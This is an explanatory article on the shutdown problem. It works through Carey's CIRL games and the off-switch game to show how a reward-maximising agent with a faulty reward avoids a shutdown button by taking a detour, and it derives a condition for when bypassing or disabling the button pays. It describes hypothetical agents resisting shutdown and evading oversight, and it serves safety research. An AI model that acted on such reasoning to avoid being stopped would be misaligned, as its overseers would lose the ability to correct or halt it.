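# Routing around the shutdown button: how a reward-maximising agent avoids a noisy human operator

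## Shutdown buttons, noisy humans and reward-maximising agents

A shutdown button is the simplest safeguard for a machine that acts on its own, because it lets a person stop the machine if it starts doing harm. But a machine that plans ahead may find ways to avoid being stopped. AI safety researchers therefore study the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that stops on request, does not interfere with the request, and otherwise does its job competently.

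*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018; first circulated in 2017) gives a small example of an agent that avoids shutdown even though the button works. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing at the start what that reward is. The agent in the example always stops when the human presses the button, but the human can press it only in certain places. The agent expects the human to press it by mistake now and then, so it takes a path that avoids those places.

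### States, actions and rewards

In one example, a delivery robot operates in a building with five rooms. It starts in the charging room with a pot of coffee, and its job is to reach the kitchen. It can go through the hall, or by the back stairs and the pantry. The only shutdown button is on the wall of the hall.

Each room is a *state*, meaning a description of the situation that is complete enough to plan from. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, here moving through a door. A *reward* is a number attached to an action in a state, here −1 for every move and an extra +10 for arriving in the kitchen. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, and its *value* is the average total reward from following it. The hall route takes two moves, so its value is 8, and the back route takes three, so its value is 7. A reward-maximising agent follows the policy with the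 highest value, so this robot goes through the hall, and it "prefers" the hall only in the sense that this route has the higher value.

Because the robot maximises its reward on average, chance can change which route it takes. Suppose the door between the hall and the kitchen jams one day in five, and a jam ends the errand. The hall route is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 on average, while the back route is still worth 7. The robot therefore takes the back stairs, even though its goal hasn't changed and nobody told it to avoid the hall.

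Such a set-up is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The standard definition also includes a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, but the robot's errand is short enough not to need one. Another common quantity, Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. From the charging room, with the jamming door, Q is 6 for the hall and 7 for the stairs.

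Carey adds to this an off state, a shutdown action that leads to it, and *button states*, in which the shutdown action is available. At every step, the human sees the state and gives an order, then the agent sees the order and acts. Outside the button states, the human can still give orders but cannot order shutdown. In the building, the hall is the only button state.

### Learning a reward from orders

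So far the robot has known its full reward function. But people can rarely write down exactly what they want, so some designs make the reward depend on a parameter θ that only the human knows. Let θ = 0 mean that she wants the coffee in the kitchen, and θ = 1 that she wants it in the pantry. The robot holds a *belief*, a probability for each value of θ. Its belief before it sees any evidence is its *prior*. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) call this arrangement a supervision POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). It is partially observable because the robot observes the state and the human's order, but never θ.

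Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function. Usually several reward functions would explain the behaviour about equally well, so *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) replaces the single best guess with a probability distribution over reward functions. The method updates this distribution using Bayes' theorem. It multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the chance that a person with that reward function would have acted as this person did, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

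Suppose the robot's prior probability for the kitchen is only 0.1, and the person orders "kitchen". If people give the wrong order 0.4% of the time, the kitchen hypothesis has a score of 0.1 × 0.996 = 0.0996 and the pantry hypothesis has a score of 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.0036. After rescaling, the kitchen has a probability of about 0.965, so one order from a reliable person is enough to overturn a strong prior.

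The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected reward under its new belief. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this is equivalent to optimising the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The equivalence holds only if the agent will learn nothing further about the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an off switch breaks this condition, since a press can give the agent information about what the human wants.

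Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a press of the shutdown button as a choice between pressing and doing nothing. Pressing corresponds to the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the path the robot was about to take. A press is therefore evidence that the human ranks standing still above the robot's plan.

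The agent learns only about θ. The formula that uses θ stays fixed, so if a programmer has put a minus sign in the wrong place, no number of orders will correct it. Carey allows for this kind of error by letting the agent's reward function sometimes differ from the human's.

### Two models of human error

The 0.4% above came from a model of the human, and the choice of model matters a good deal later on.

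Carey uses a fixed error rate that doesn't depend on how bad the mistake would be. The human gives the best order with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random from the available orders, with ε between 0 and 0.01. The random pick can be the best order, so with two orders available the human gives the wrong one with probability ε/2, and ε = 0.008 gives the 0.4%. The noise is an assumption in the agent's model of the human, so the agent would plan for errors even if the human never made any.

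The other model is the *softmax* or "Boltzmann" model, in which the probability of an order a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β). Milli and colleagues call a person who behaves this way noisily rational. As β approaches 0 she always gives the best order, and as β grows without limit her orders become random. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. (Some papers multiply by the parameter instead of dividing, so that a high number means a reliable person. Jeon and colleagues do this.)

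If the human should let the robot carry on and β = 1, the softmax model gives a 27% chance that she presses the button by mistake when carrying on is worth 1 to her, 0.7% when it is worth 5, and 0.03% when it is worth 8. The fixed-rate model gives 0.4% in all three cases. So under the fixed-rate model, the agent's expected loss from mistaken presses keeps rising with the value of the errand, whereas under the softmax model it falls once that value is more than slight.

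Neither model is obviously right. A slip of the hand has little to do with the stakes, which favours the fixed rate. People probably do take more care over a deliberate decision to stop a machine when the stakes are higher, but only if they can see what the stakes are.

### Why stopping counts as a loss

Suppose the robot is in the hall and the kitchen door works. If it continues, it gets 10 for arriving, less 1 for the move, a net reward of 9. If someone shuts it down in the hall, it gets 0. The button press therefore reduces its reward by 9, a calculation that includes nothing like a fear of death.

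Omohundro made this point more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection, which are tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper, he gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once someone has turned it off, so its utility function assigns very low utility to any action that lets this happen.

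Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, coined the best-known phrase for why a machine would avoid being switched off, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which appears on one of his slides for a 2017 Future of Life Institute workshop. In a 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he wrote that a machine's wish to keep existing follows from having any purpose at all, rather than being innate or put there by people. In his toy example, quoted in the blog post *Fetch The Coffee!*, fetching coffee is the only reward, another party has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that removes that party. The optimal policy includes pressing the button, however small that chance, as long as pressing it doesn't itself reduce the reward. If removing the risk does reduce the reward, as the extra move by the back stairs does, the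 agent has to weigh that loss against the risk.

The usual claim is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but there are exceptions. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) models death as a permanent state with zero reward. In its formal analysis, an agent's drive to preserve itself depends on the range of rewards it can get. Zero is a bad outcome only if the agent can get something better. A robot that received −1 for every move and could get no reward in the kitchen would do best to stop at once. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers exploiting this by giving a system the goal of being shut down, but says the idea needs more work.

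Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a different doubt. An agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Survival can help with one goal without helping with the whole set, so inferring that an agent will resist shutdown because survival is useful requires assumptions about what its goals are and how much weight each has. This seems right about agents in general, but it has little force against the coffee robot, whose reward function is fully specified, so anyone can calculate whether avoiding shutdown increases its expected reward. It is less clear how closely the systems people actually build resemble the coffee robot.

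### Four requirements

What would a well-behaved agent look like? Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, even though rational agents by default have reasons to resist. For the case of a shutdown button they turned this into a list of conditions, four of which Carey takes over:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when a human presses the button.
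2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself.
4. It has an incentive to create sub-agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.

The original list has a fifth entry, that the agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal. Without it a brick would pass.

The third condition is needed because people press shutdown buttons when things go badly. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with a strong enough incentive to have the button pressed could cause harm on purpose to make that happen. The fourth is needed because a sub-agent, a program or machine that works on the original agent's behalf, can keep running after the original shuts down. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that sub-agents "may not get the message" about the shutdown.

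All four conditions are about the agent's incentives, which is a stricter standard than good conduct. An agent that would gain by resisting does not meet them, even if its makers have blocked every way of resisting they could think of. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a capable agent may find a way its makers missed.

### Ignoring, disabling and avoiding

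The robot could defeat its button in several ways that are easy to confuse. It could *ignore* a press, rolling on to the kitchen after the person in the hall pushes the button. It could *disable* the button beforehand by cutting the wire, blocking the person's way or talking her out of pressing it. Or it could *avoid* the button by taking the back stairs, so that it is never in a state where she can press it. Carey's example is about avoiding, which is also called a "detour" or "routing around" the button.

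Formal models often treat disabling the shutdown button and avoiding it as the same action. In the off-switch game, where a robot decides whether to leave a human able to stop it, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a single action to represent every way of bypassing the human. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose model Thorstad recounts, lets the agent leave the button alone, prevent a press or cause one, and a detour would count as preventing a press. Combining the two doesn't affect the agent's calculation, which depends only on the chance of a press and the reward lost by lowering it.

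This difference matters a great deal to people who design safeguards. They can directly address ignoring with an *override*, a hard-coded rule that makes the agent shut down whenever a human presses the button, whatever the agent's own estimate of the situation. They can guard against disabling by protecting the wire and checking it for damage. But a robot that takes the back stairs has refused no order and damaged nothing, and it may have had a good reason to go that way. Carey still counts the detour as a breach of the second condition. It also breaches the fourth, because a move to a state without a button can equally represent an agent turning itself into one that has no button.

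The override also gives the robot a reason to avoid the button. A robot that kept going after a press would lose nothing by passing the button, so it would have no reason to take the longer route. With the override, a press ends the errand, so the robot accounts for the person in the hall when it plans its route, much as it did for the jamming door.

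## A worked game in which the agent goes around the button

Carey wrote his games as a reply to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who had shown that a machine unsure of its reward can have good reason to let a person switch it off, because it can learn something about what she wants from her choice. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of the work by Carey, then an assistant research fellow there, traces the disagreement to the assumption, behind the known assurances, that the system has no errors. Carey drops that assumption by giving some agents a reward function with one wrong sign, then asks how much a shutdown button helps.

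Carey starts with a game that has no button. He then adds a button the agent may ignore, then an override that makes the agent obey the button, and finally a path that avoids the button. These are Figures 1 to 4 in the version published at the AIES conference. (The numbering differs in the 2017 preprint, where the game with the path around the button is Figure 3a.) For each game, Carey asks whether the human has any policy, meaning any rule for giving orders, that earns her more than zero on average. She gets zero when the agent shuts down, so she would be better off not playing a game with a negative value.

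### The formal definition

Carey calls his set-up a supervision POMDP with imperfection, the imperfection being that the agent's formula for the reward can be wrong. His definition has eight parts:

- S, the states of the world, including a starting state
- S_T, the terminal states, where the game ends, including an off state
- S_B, the button states
- Θ, the possible values of the human's parameter θ
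- A, the actions, including the shutdown action
- R_H, the human's reward function, which depends on the state, the action and θ
- T, the rule that gives the chance of each next state after an action
- P0, the distribution from which the game draws both θ and the agent's own reward function, R_R

P0 introduces the imperfection, because the R_R it supplies may differ from R_H. The definition has no discount factor, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

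The game begins with the draw from P0. At each step after that, the human gives an order and the agent acts, until the game reaches a terminal state.

The agent uses Bayes' theorem to learn about θ from the human's orders, then takes the action with the highest expected reward according to R_R. It assumes that the human is also pursuing R_R, and that she gives the best order by that formula except for random slips at a fixed rate ε, which is below 0.01. P0 includes the chance of a fault, but the agent's belief covers only θ, so it doesn't allow for R_R being wrong.

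In all four games, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Independently, 90% of agents receive the correct reward function R1, which equals R_H, and 10% receive the faulty one, R2. The worst combination, a faulty agent working for a human with θ = 1, therefore occurs 5% of the time.

R1 and R2 differ in one sign. The reward for the main task is 2 − 52θ under R1 and 2 + 52θ under R2. When θ = 1, this is −50 under R1 and 54 under R2, so the faulty agent treats the human's worst outcome as the best one available. When θ = 0, the two functions agree on a reward of 2, so a designer who tested the machine only on people with θ = 0 would find nothing wrong with it.

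Mistakes of this kind do happen. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes one from an experiment that trained a language model on human judgements. A code change flipped the sign of both the reward and a penalty that kept the model close to ordinary language. Together, while the authors slept, the two errors led the model to produce fluent text that was as negative in sentiment as it could make it. That bug reversed the whole reward rather than one term, as Carey's does, but in both cases the system competently pursued the wrong goal.

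### No button

In the first game, the agent chooses once. Action a leads to a second state and then to the main task, which gives a reward of 2 − 52θ under the human's reward function. Action a' gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. A human with θ = 0 prefers a, because 2 is greater than 1, while a human with θ = 1 prefers a', because a would give −50.

An agent with R1 needs her order to tell these cases apart. Going by its prior alone, a is worth the average of 2 and −50, which is −24, and the agent would take the safe 1. Suppose she orders a. With two orders available and ε at 0.01, a human with θ = 1 would give that order by mistake 0.5% of the time. Since the two values of θ started out equally likely, 0.5% is also the agent's new probability for θ = 1. Action a is now worth 2 − 52 × 0.005 = 1.74, so the agent follows the order. (The human has to be fairly reliable for this to work.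 If ε were above about 3.8%, the agent would take the safe 1 whatever she ordered.)

An agent with R2 always takes a, whatever the human orders, because R2 gives at least 2 for a and only 1 for a'. When θ = 1, the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, so it lowers her average by 2.5. No outcome gives her more than 2, so the other 95% of games add at most 1.9. Carey concludes that her average must be negative.

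Her best possible average is −1.05. A correct agent brings her 2 when θ = 0 and 1 when θ = 1, a faulty agent brings her 2 when θ = 0, and the remaining case costs her 50:

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

### A button the agent may ignore

Carey now makes the second state a button state, where the human can order shutdown. Shutdown gives a reward of 0, which for a human with θ = 1 is 50 better than letting the agent go on. But the agent still decides whether to obey.

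Under R2, continuing scores 2 or 54 and shutting down scores 0. No belief about θ makes shutting down the better choice, so the faulty agent continues and the human's average stays at −1.05. The agent therefore fails the first of the four requirements for corrigibility, which is that it has an incentive to shut down when a human presses the button.

The agent learns nothing about θ from being told to stop. By Bayes' theorem, evidence shifts a belief only when it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. According to R2, the best first order is a and the best second order is to continue, whichever value θ has. An order of a' or a press of the button must therefore be a slip, and a slip is equally probable under both values. The agent's belief stays at fifty-fifty, and its estimate of the main task stays at 28, the average of 2 and 54.

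Suppose a human with θ = 1 orders a' and then, when the agent goes ahead anyway, orders shutdown. In the agent's model, the first order has a probability of at most 1 in 200. The second has a probability of at most 1 in 300, because three orders are available in the button state. Both should therefore occur in at most 1 in 60,000 games. A person who saw something so improbable would begin to doubt her assumptions, but the agent compares only θ = 0 with θ = 1, and both values give these orders the same low probability.

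This is also why the reassuring theorems don't apply. Milli and colleagues proved that an agent that acts on its best estimate of θ, even against orders, does at least as well for the human, on average, as one that obeys blindly. The proof requires the agent's belief about θ to be the correct one given the orders, but the faulty agent's belief is incorrect and further orders don't improve it. For a human with θ = 1 in the game without a button, obeying would have brought her 1, while the agent's own choice brings her −50. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) attribute the earlier result to an inaccurate prior and conclude that such a prior undermines the power of instructions to correct important errors.

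### An override

If the agent's judgement is the problem, the obvious fix is to take the shutdown decision away from it. Carey's third game does this with an override, a crude version of the small verified shutdown module he later recommends. The agent knows about the override and makes all its other decisions freely.

The human can now win with a simple policy that Carey gives her. She orders a' first, then presses the button if the agent reaches the button state anyway. A correct agent takes her first order as evidence that θ = 1 and does a', which gives her a payoff of 1. A faulty agent ignores the order, enters the button state and stops there, which gives her 0. Her average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

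This policy works without her using what she knows about θ. It gives up the 2 she could have had whenever θ = 0, and it stops faulty agents that would have done her no harm. A better policy is to order a and let the agent continue when θ = 0, and to order a' and press if necessary when θ = 1. That brings her

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.45

and she cannot do better, because in each of the four cases she now gets the most that the agent's behaviour allows. The only change from the game without an override is in the last term, where the loss of 50 has become 0.

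The faulty agent still enters the button state in this game, even though it estimates that a press would reduce its reward by 28. Its only alternative is the safe action, which gives a reward of 1. The override works here partly because the agent has no other way to reach the main task.

### An override with a way around it

The fourth game supplies one. Carey adds an action a'' at the start, which leads to the last step of the main task without passing through the button state. The whole game is small enough to write out:

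| Where the agent is | Action | Where it leads | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | Button state | 0 |
| Start | a' | End of the game | 1 |
| Start | a'' | Last step | 0 |
| Button state | Shutdown | Off | 0 |
| Button state | a, a' or a'' | Last step | 0 |
| Last step | a, a' or a'' | End of the game | 2 − 52θ under R1, 2 + 52θ under R2 |

At the last step, which isn't a button state, the human can still give orders, but they all lead to the same result. The "detour" is one move shorter than the path through the button state. Since moves between states carry no penalty and there is no discounting, the agent's choice depends only on the button, not on the lengths of the paths.

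**The faulty agent's sum.** If it takes a'', it reaches the last step for certain and expects 28. If it takes a, it reaches the last step unless the human presses. By R2 she has no reason to press whatever θ is, so a press can come only from a slip. A slip happens with probability ε, and then she picks at random from four orders (a, a', a'' and shutdown), so the chance of a press is ε/4. The path through the button state is therefore worth

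28(1 − ε/4)

With ε at its limit of 0.01, the chance of a press is 0.25% and the path is worth 27.93. The detour gains the agent at most 0.07. The agent still takes the detour because it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, however small the margin.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same calculation to explain what goes wrong when a machine treats the person at the switch as an ordinary part of the environment. If she lets the machine act with some fixed probability p, regardless of what the action is worth, then waiting for her is worth p times the value of acting, while acting directly is worth the full value. They contrast a person who has reasons for switching the machine off with a bolt of lightning, which has none. Carey's faulty agent starts with a model of a person who has reasons, but the wrong sign removes every reason she could have for pressing the button,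 so a press in the model is like a lightning strike. The agent is uncertain about θ throughout, but only about whether the task is worth 2 or 54, and stopping is worse than either.

A human with θ = 1 loses 50 if the agent continues, so she would press the button on purpose. She would press every time if she made no errors, and 99.25% of the time at the highest error rate the agent allows for. A human with θ = 0 would let the agent continue. Averaged over θ, a human who makes no errors would press in half of all games in which a faulty agent enters the button state. The agent treats a press as a rare accident and puts its chance at no more than one in 400.

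The correct agents still bring the human 2 or 1, depending on θ. The faulty agent brings her 2 when θ = 0, but when θ = 1 it goes around the button and she loses 50, as she would if there were no button. Her best average falls from 1.45 to −1.05, a drop of 2.5, which is 5% of 50. Her average is lower still under Carey's simpler policy, because she never gets the full 2 from a correct agent. It falls from 0.9 to −1.5.

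| Game | AIES figure | What the faulty agent does when θ = 1 | Human's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No button | 1 | Completes the task | −1.05 |
| Button the agent may ignore | 2 | Ignores the press | −1.05 |
| Override | 3 | Stops in the button state | 1.45 |
| Override and detour | 4 | Avoids the button state | −1.05 |

Carey's paper gives the 0.9, the contribution of −2.5 and the conclusion that the human can't win the fourth game. The values 0.07, 1.45 and −1.05 aren't in the paper, but they follow from its rewards and probabilities if the real human makes no mistakes.

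The two sides of the exchange are far apart in size. Given a faulty agent, the path through the button state brings the human 2 or 0, an average of 1. The detour brings her 2 or −50, an average of −24. So she loses 25 for the sake of at most 0.07 by the agent's own reckoning, more than 350 times as much. (Strictly, the two numbers are on different scales, since one comes from R2 and the other from R1. But R2 was meant to be R1, and the two agree on every reward that doesn't involve the wrong sign.)

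### When going around pays

The same comparison works for any agent choosing between a path through a button state and a path around it. Let V be the total reward the agent gets if it continues, C the total it gets if the human shuts it down, and k the reward it loses by taking the detour, all measured by the agent's own reward function. Let q be the agent's estimate of the chance of a press.

On the detour nobody can press, so the agent gets V less the cost, and expects

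E[V] − k

where E means the expected, or average, value. On the path through the button state it gets V if nobody presses and C if somebody does. Put differently, it gets V in every case, except that a press takes away V and gives C in its place. It therefore expects

E[V] − q·E[V − C | press]

The bar means "given": E[V − C | press] is the average loss from being stopped in those cases where a press happens. The detour is worth more when the first expression exceeds the second, and E[V] cancels:

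**q·E[V − C | press] > k**

The left side of this routing condition is the loss the agent expects from the button, and the right side is the reward it gives up by avoiding it. The derivation assumes that an override is in place so that a press stops the agent, that the detour removes any chance of a press, that the task is worth the same by either path, and that the agent learns nothing in the button state that would change what it does next. These assumptions all hold for the faulty agent in Carey's fourth game. There q is at most 0.0025, V is 28 on average, and C and k are both 0, so the condition becomes 0.07 > 0.

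The coffee robot does not meet the condition. Taking the back stairs adds one move, so k = 1. From the hall, continuing to the kitchen is worth 9 and being shut down is worth 0. If the person in the hall presses by mistake 0.4% of the time, the left side is 0.004 × 9 = 0.036, far less than 1, and the robot walks past the button. It would take the stairs only if it put the chance of a press above one in nine.

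The loss V − C is averaged only over cases where the human presses the button, because in general the chance of a mistaken press can depend on θ. In the model used by Carey's faulty agent, a slip is equally likely whatever θ is, so the unconditional average E[V − C] would give the same result. Suppose the faulty agent instead used the softmax model with β = 1, in which larger mistakes are rarer. If θ = 0, stopping the agent would lose 2, and the model gives this mistake a chance of about 4.3%. If θ = 1, it would lose 54, and the chance is practically zero. Before any orders, q is therefore about 2.2%, and nearly every press in the model comes from a human for whom the task is worth 2. The average loss given a press is about 2 instead of 28, and the left side is about 0.043. This is still above zero, so the agent still takes the free detour.

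Under the softmax model, the faulty agent also draws the wrong conclusion from the human's order. A human with θ = 1 would order a' at the start. The agent takes this order for a mistake, and since the model makes mistakes that lose little reward far more likely than those that lose a lot, it concludes that θ is almost certainly 0.

A press can also be evidence that continuing would be bad. Then E[V | press] is low, and the left side can be negative even when the agent expects the task to be good on average. An agent with R1 in the same game is in this position, and it goes through the button state.

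Carey's faulty agent is indifferent between the detour and the button state when the penalty for the detour is k = 0.07 (taking ε at its limit). If the penalty is any larger, the agent goes through the button state, a human with θ = 1 stops it there, and her average returns to 1.45. By the agent's own estimate, 0.07 is a quarter of one percent of what the task is worth, so a very small penalty on the detour would protect the human from a loss of 50.

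This isn't very reassuring, because the penalty for avoiding the button has to appear in the agent's reward function, which is the part that may be wrong. The penalty needed also grows with the size of the error. If the faulty term were 5,200θ instead of 52θ, the agent would value the task at 2,602 on average and accept a penalty of up to about 6.5 to avoid the button. A designer who doesn't know the error can't know how large the penalty needs to be.

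The figure of 0.07 also depends on the agent being badly wrong about how often people press. A faulty agent could still hold R2 but have accurate statistics about its human, perhaps from the records of earlier machines. It would know that she presses half the time, and always when θ = 1. According to R2, the task is worth 54 in those cases, so the left side becomes 0.5 × 54 = 27. This agent would give up almost the whole value of the task to avoid the button. Improving its knowledge of human behaviour without improving its reward function makes the incentive nearly 400 times stronger.

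### The same comparison in other models

Thornley's model of the shutdown problem leads to a similar condition from more general premises. In Thorstad's description of the model, someone presses the button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone, and with a lower probability f if the agent tries to prevent a press. Under Thornley's theorem, an agent reliably chooses to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed to what it expects to get with the button pressed.

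The theorem does not mention how large the preference is or how far the probability falls, and the reason lies in one of its six assumptions. The agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to influence the button. Influencing the button is therefore free, which in the routing condition means k = 0. If prevention only lowers the chance of a press, and doesn't change what kind of press is likely, the condition becomes

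(g − f)·E[V − C | press] > k

and with k = 0 any reduction in the chance of an unwelcome press is enough. Carey's fourth game is the case with g = ε/4 and f = 0. Real machines will seldom find a detour that costs exactly nothing, and how much weight the theorem can bear in practice depends partly on how close to nothing the cost is.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which the agent must take a detour to disable shutdown requests. An agent on a grid has to reach a target tile, and on the way it must cross a tile that may send it a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request it receives, as in Carey's second game. If the designer bans refusals, the best plan is to push the disabling button before heading for the target.

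Here the agent disables the safeguard instead of avoiding it, and k is the extra steps this takes. The agent makes the trip because it expects to lose more from the risk of being stopped on the direct route than from the extra steps. Hudson ranks the options by the agent's original goal: going straight and refusing requests is best, going to the button is second, and going straight while accepting requests is last. A ban on refusals removes the first option, so going to the button becomes the agent's best remaining option. Carey's override has the same effect on the faulty agent.

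Carey and Everitt later distinguished two requirements. The agent must be obedient, meaning it shuts down whenever the human asks. Its behaviour must also ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning she asks whenever letting the agent proceed would be worse for her, in expectation, than stopping it. The override makes Carey's faulty agent obedient. But when the agent takes the detour, a human with θ = 1 never gets the chance to ask, so the agent does not ensure vigilance. It would still pass a test that only checked whether it stopped when someone pressed the button.

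### The noise and the wrong sign

The human's slips and the programmer's error both appear in Carey's fourth game, and it is easy to credit the slips with too much.

The slips determine which path the faulty agent takes. If ε were exactly 0, the agent would see no chance of a press, both paths would be worth 28, and maximising expected reward would not favour either. Any ε above 0, whether one in a million or one in a hundred, makes the agent take the detour. This happens only because the detour carries no penalty. With even a small penalty, the agent would take the detour only if it expected enough noise. At k = 0.01, for instance, ε would have to be above roughly 0.14%.

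The human's average payoff, however, is −1.05 for every value of ε that sends the faulty agent around the button. She loses 50 because the faulty agent is rewarded for completing a task that harms her. If every agent had R1, her average would be 1.5, even with the same noise in the model and the same detour available.

The game loses her value on average if more than one agent in 17, or about 5.9%, is faulty, because each correct agent is worth an average of 1.5 to her and each faulty one −24. Carey's rate of 10% is above this threshold. The threshold depends on his choice of −50 as the worst outcome, and a worse outcome would lower it.

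Carey says that a wrong prior would produce the same trouble as a wrong sign, with trivial changes to the argument, and that a badly chosen discount rate can cause related problems. Suppose an agent has the correct reward function R1, but its programmers have mistakenly given it a prior that makes it certain that θ = 0. It values the main task at 2 and counts every press as a slip, because Bayesian updating can't change a belief held with certainty. Going around the button gains it at most 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. A human with θ = 1 then loses 50, as before.

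## The view that a press is information

Carey's faulty agent treats a press as an accident because, according to its reward function, the human never has a reason to stop it. But if an agent thinks that its plan might be bad for the human, and that she would know, then a press is evidence about the plan. An agent trying to serve her interests can use that evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based a safety proposal on this idea. They argue that designers should make machines uncertain about what humans want, because such a machine gains by letting humans control its off switch.

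### The off-switch game

Their game has a robot, a human and one possible action. The action is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it, and the robot's goal is to get her as much utility as it can. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- Act straight away, which yields U.
- Wait, which means telling her its plan and letting her decide. She either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
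- Switch itself off, which yields 0.

Carey's detour counts as acting straight away.

Write π(U) for the probability that she allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

The first term is what the robot gets on average by waiting. The second is the most it can get without her, since on its own it would act if it expected a gain and switch itself off if it expected a loss.

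If the operator decides at random, waiting for her decision brings the robot only a fixed share of the action's expected utility, E[U]. Waiting therefore never beats the better of the other two options, acting at once or switching itself off, whether the action looks good or bad. For example, if the action looks worth −7 and she allows 95% of actions regardless of their merit, waiting brings −6.65, and the robot would do better to switch itself off, which brings 0.

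### A human who makes no mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their Theorem 1 that she allows the action whenever U is zero or more and switches the robot off whenever U is negative. They prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Waiting gives the same result as acting when the action is good and avoids the loss when it is bad, so waiting is better than acting by Pr(U < 0) times the average loss. Waiting gives the same result as switching off when the action is bad and collects the gain when it is good, so waiting is better than switching off by Pr(U > 0) times the average gain. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, neither of which can be negative.

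*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells a numerical example of this from Russell. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the hotel is worth 30 on average when she does. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

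A more confident robot still gains by asking. If its belief runs from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But the gain has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, and it goes to zero as the robot's doubts disappear.

Corollary 1 states that if a robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs. If the robot is sure the action is worth 10 and expects the human to press the button by mistake once in a hundred times, it gets 9.9 on average by waiting and 10 by acting. Carey's faulty agent is in nearly the same position, because it is certain that the task is worth more than zero, which is enough to remove the benefit of asking.

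### How many mistakes the agent will put up with

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. There has to be a point between a perfect human and a toddler where it stops being worthwhile for the machine to wait for the human's decision.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting is worth

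0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

so the agent bypasses her only if 9 − 11e is less than 7, which means that e must exceed 2/11, or about 18%.

At e = 10%, half of all presses are mistakes, but the agent still waits because a correct press saves 20 and a mistaken one loses only 10. At e = 2/11, there are two mistaken presses for every correct one, so the savings and losses cancel.

The routing condition gives the same answer. V is the value of the action, C is 0 because being switched off has a payoff of 0, and k is 0 because the game has no penalty for bypassing the human. The left side, q·E[V − C | press], is 11e − 2, which is positive when e is above 2/11.

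The agent's tolerance for human error depends heavily on how likely it thinks the bad case is. If it lowers that probability from 10% to 1%, it tolerates an error rate of only about 2%, and at 0.1% the limit is about 0.2%. If it rules out the bad case, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so it prefers to act whenever e is above zero. The human may be equally reliable in all these cases, because only the agent's belief about its own action has changed.

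Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the comparison to other beliefs and other patterns of human error. In their version the human can be more reliable about good actions than about bad ones, or the reverse. Worked out from their expected values, the agent acts without waiting when

Pr(good) × Pr(press if good) × average gain > Pr(bad) × Pr(press if bad) × average loss

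The left side is the reward lost to mistaken presses, and the right side is the loss that correct presses prevent. In the example, suppose the human presses by mistake on 5% of good actions. The left side is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. The right side is 2 times the share of bad actions she catches, so the agent bypasses her only if she catches fewer than 22.5% of them. A well-informed agent may therefore keep asking even a quite inattentive supervisor, as long as she seldom presses by mistake.

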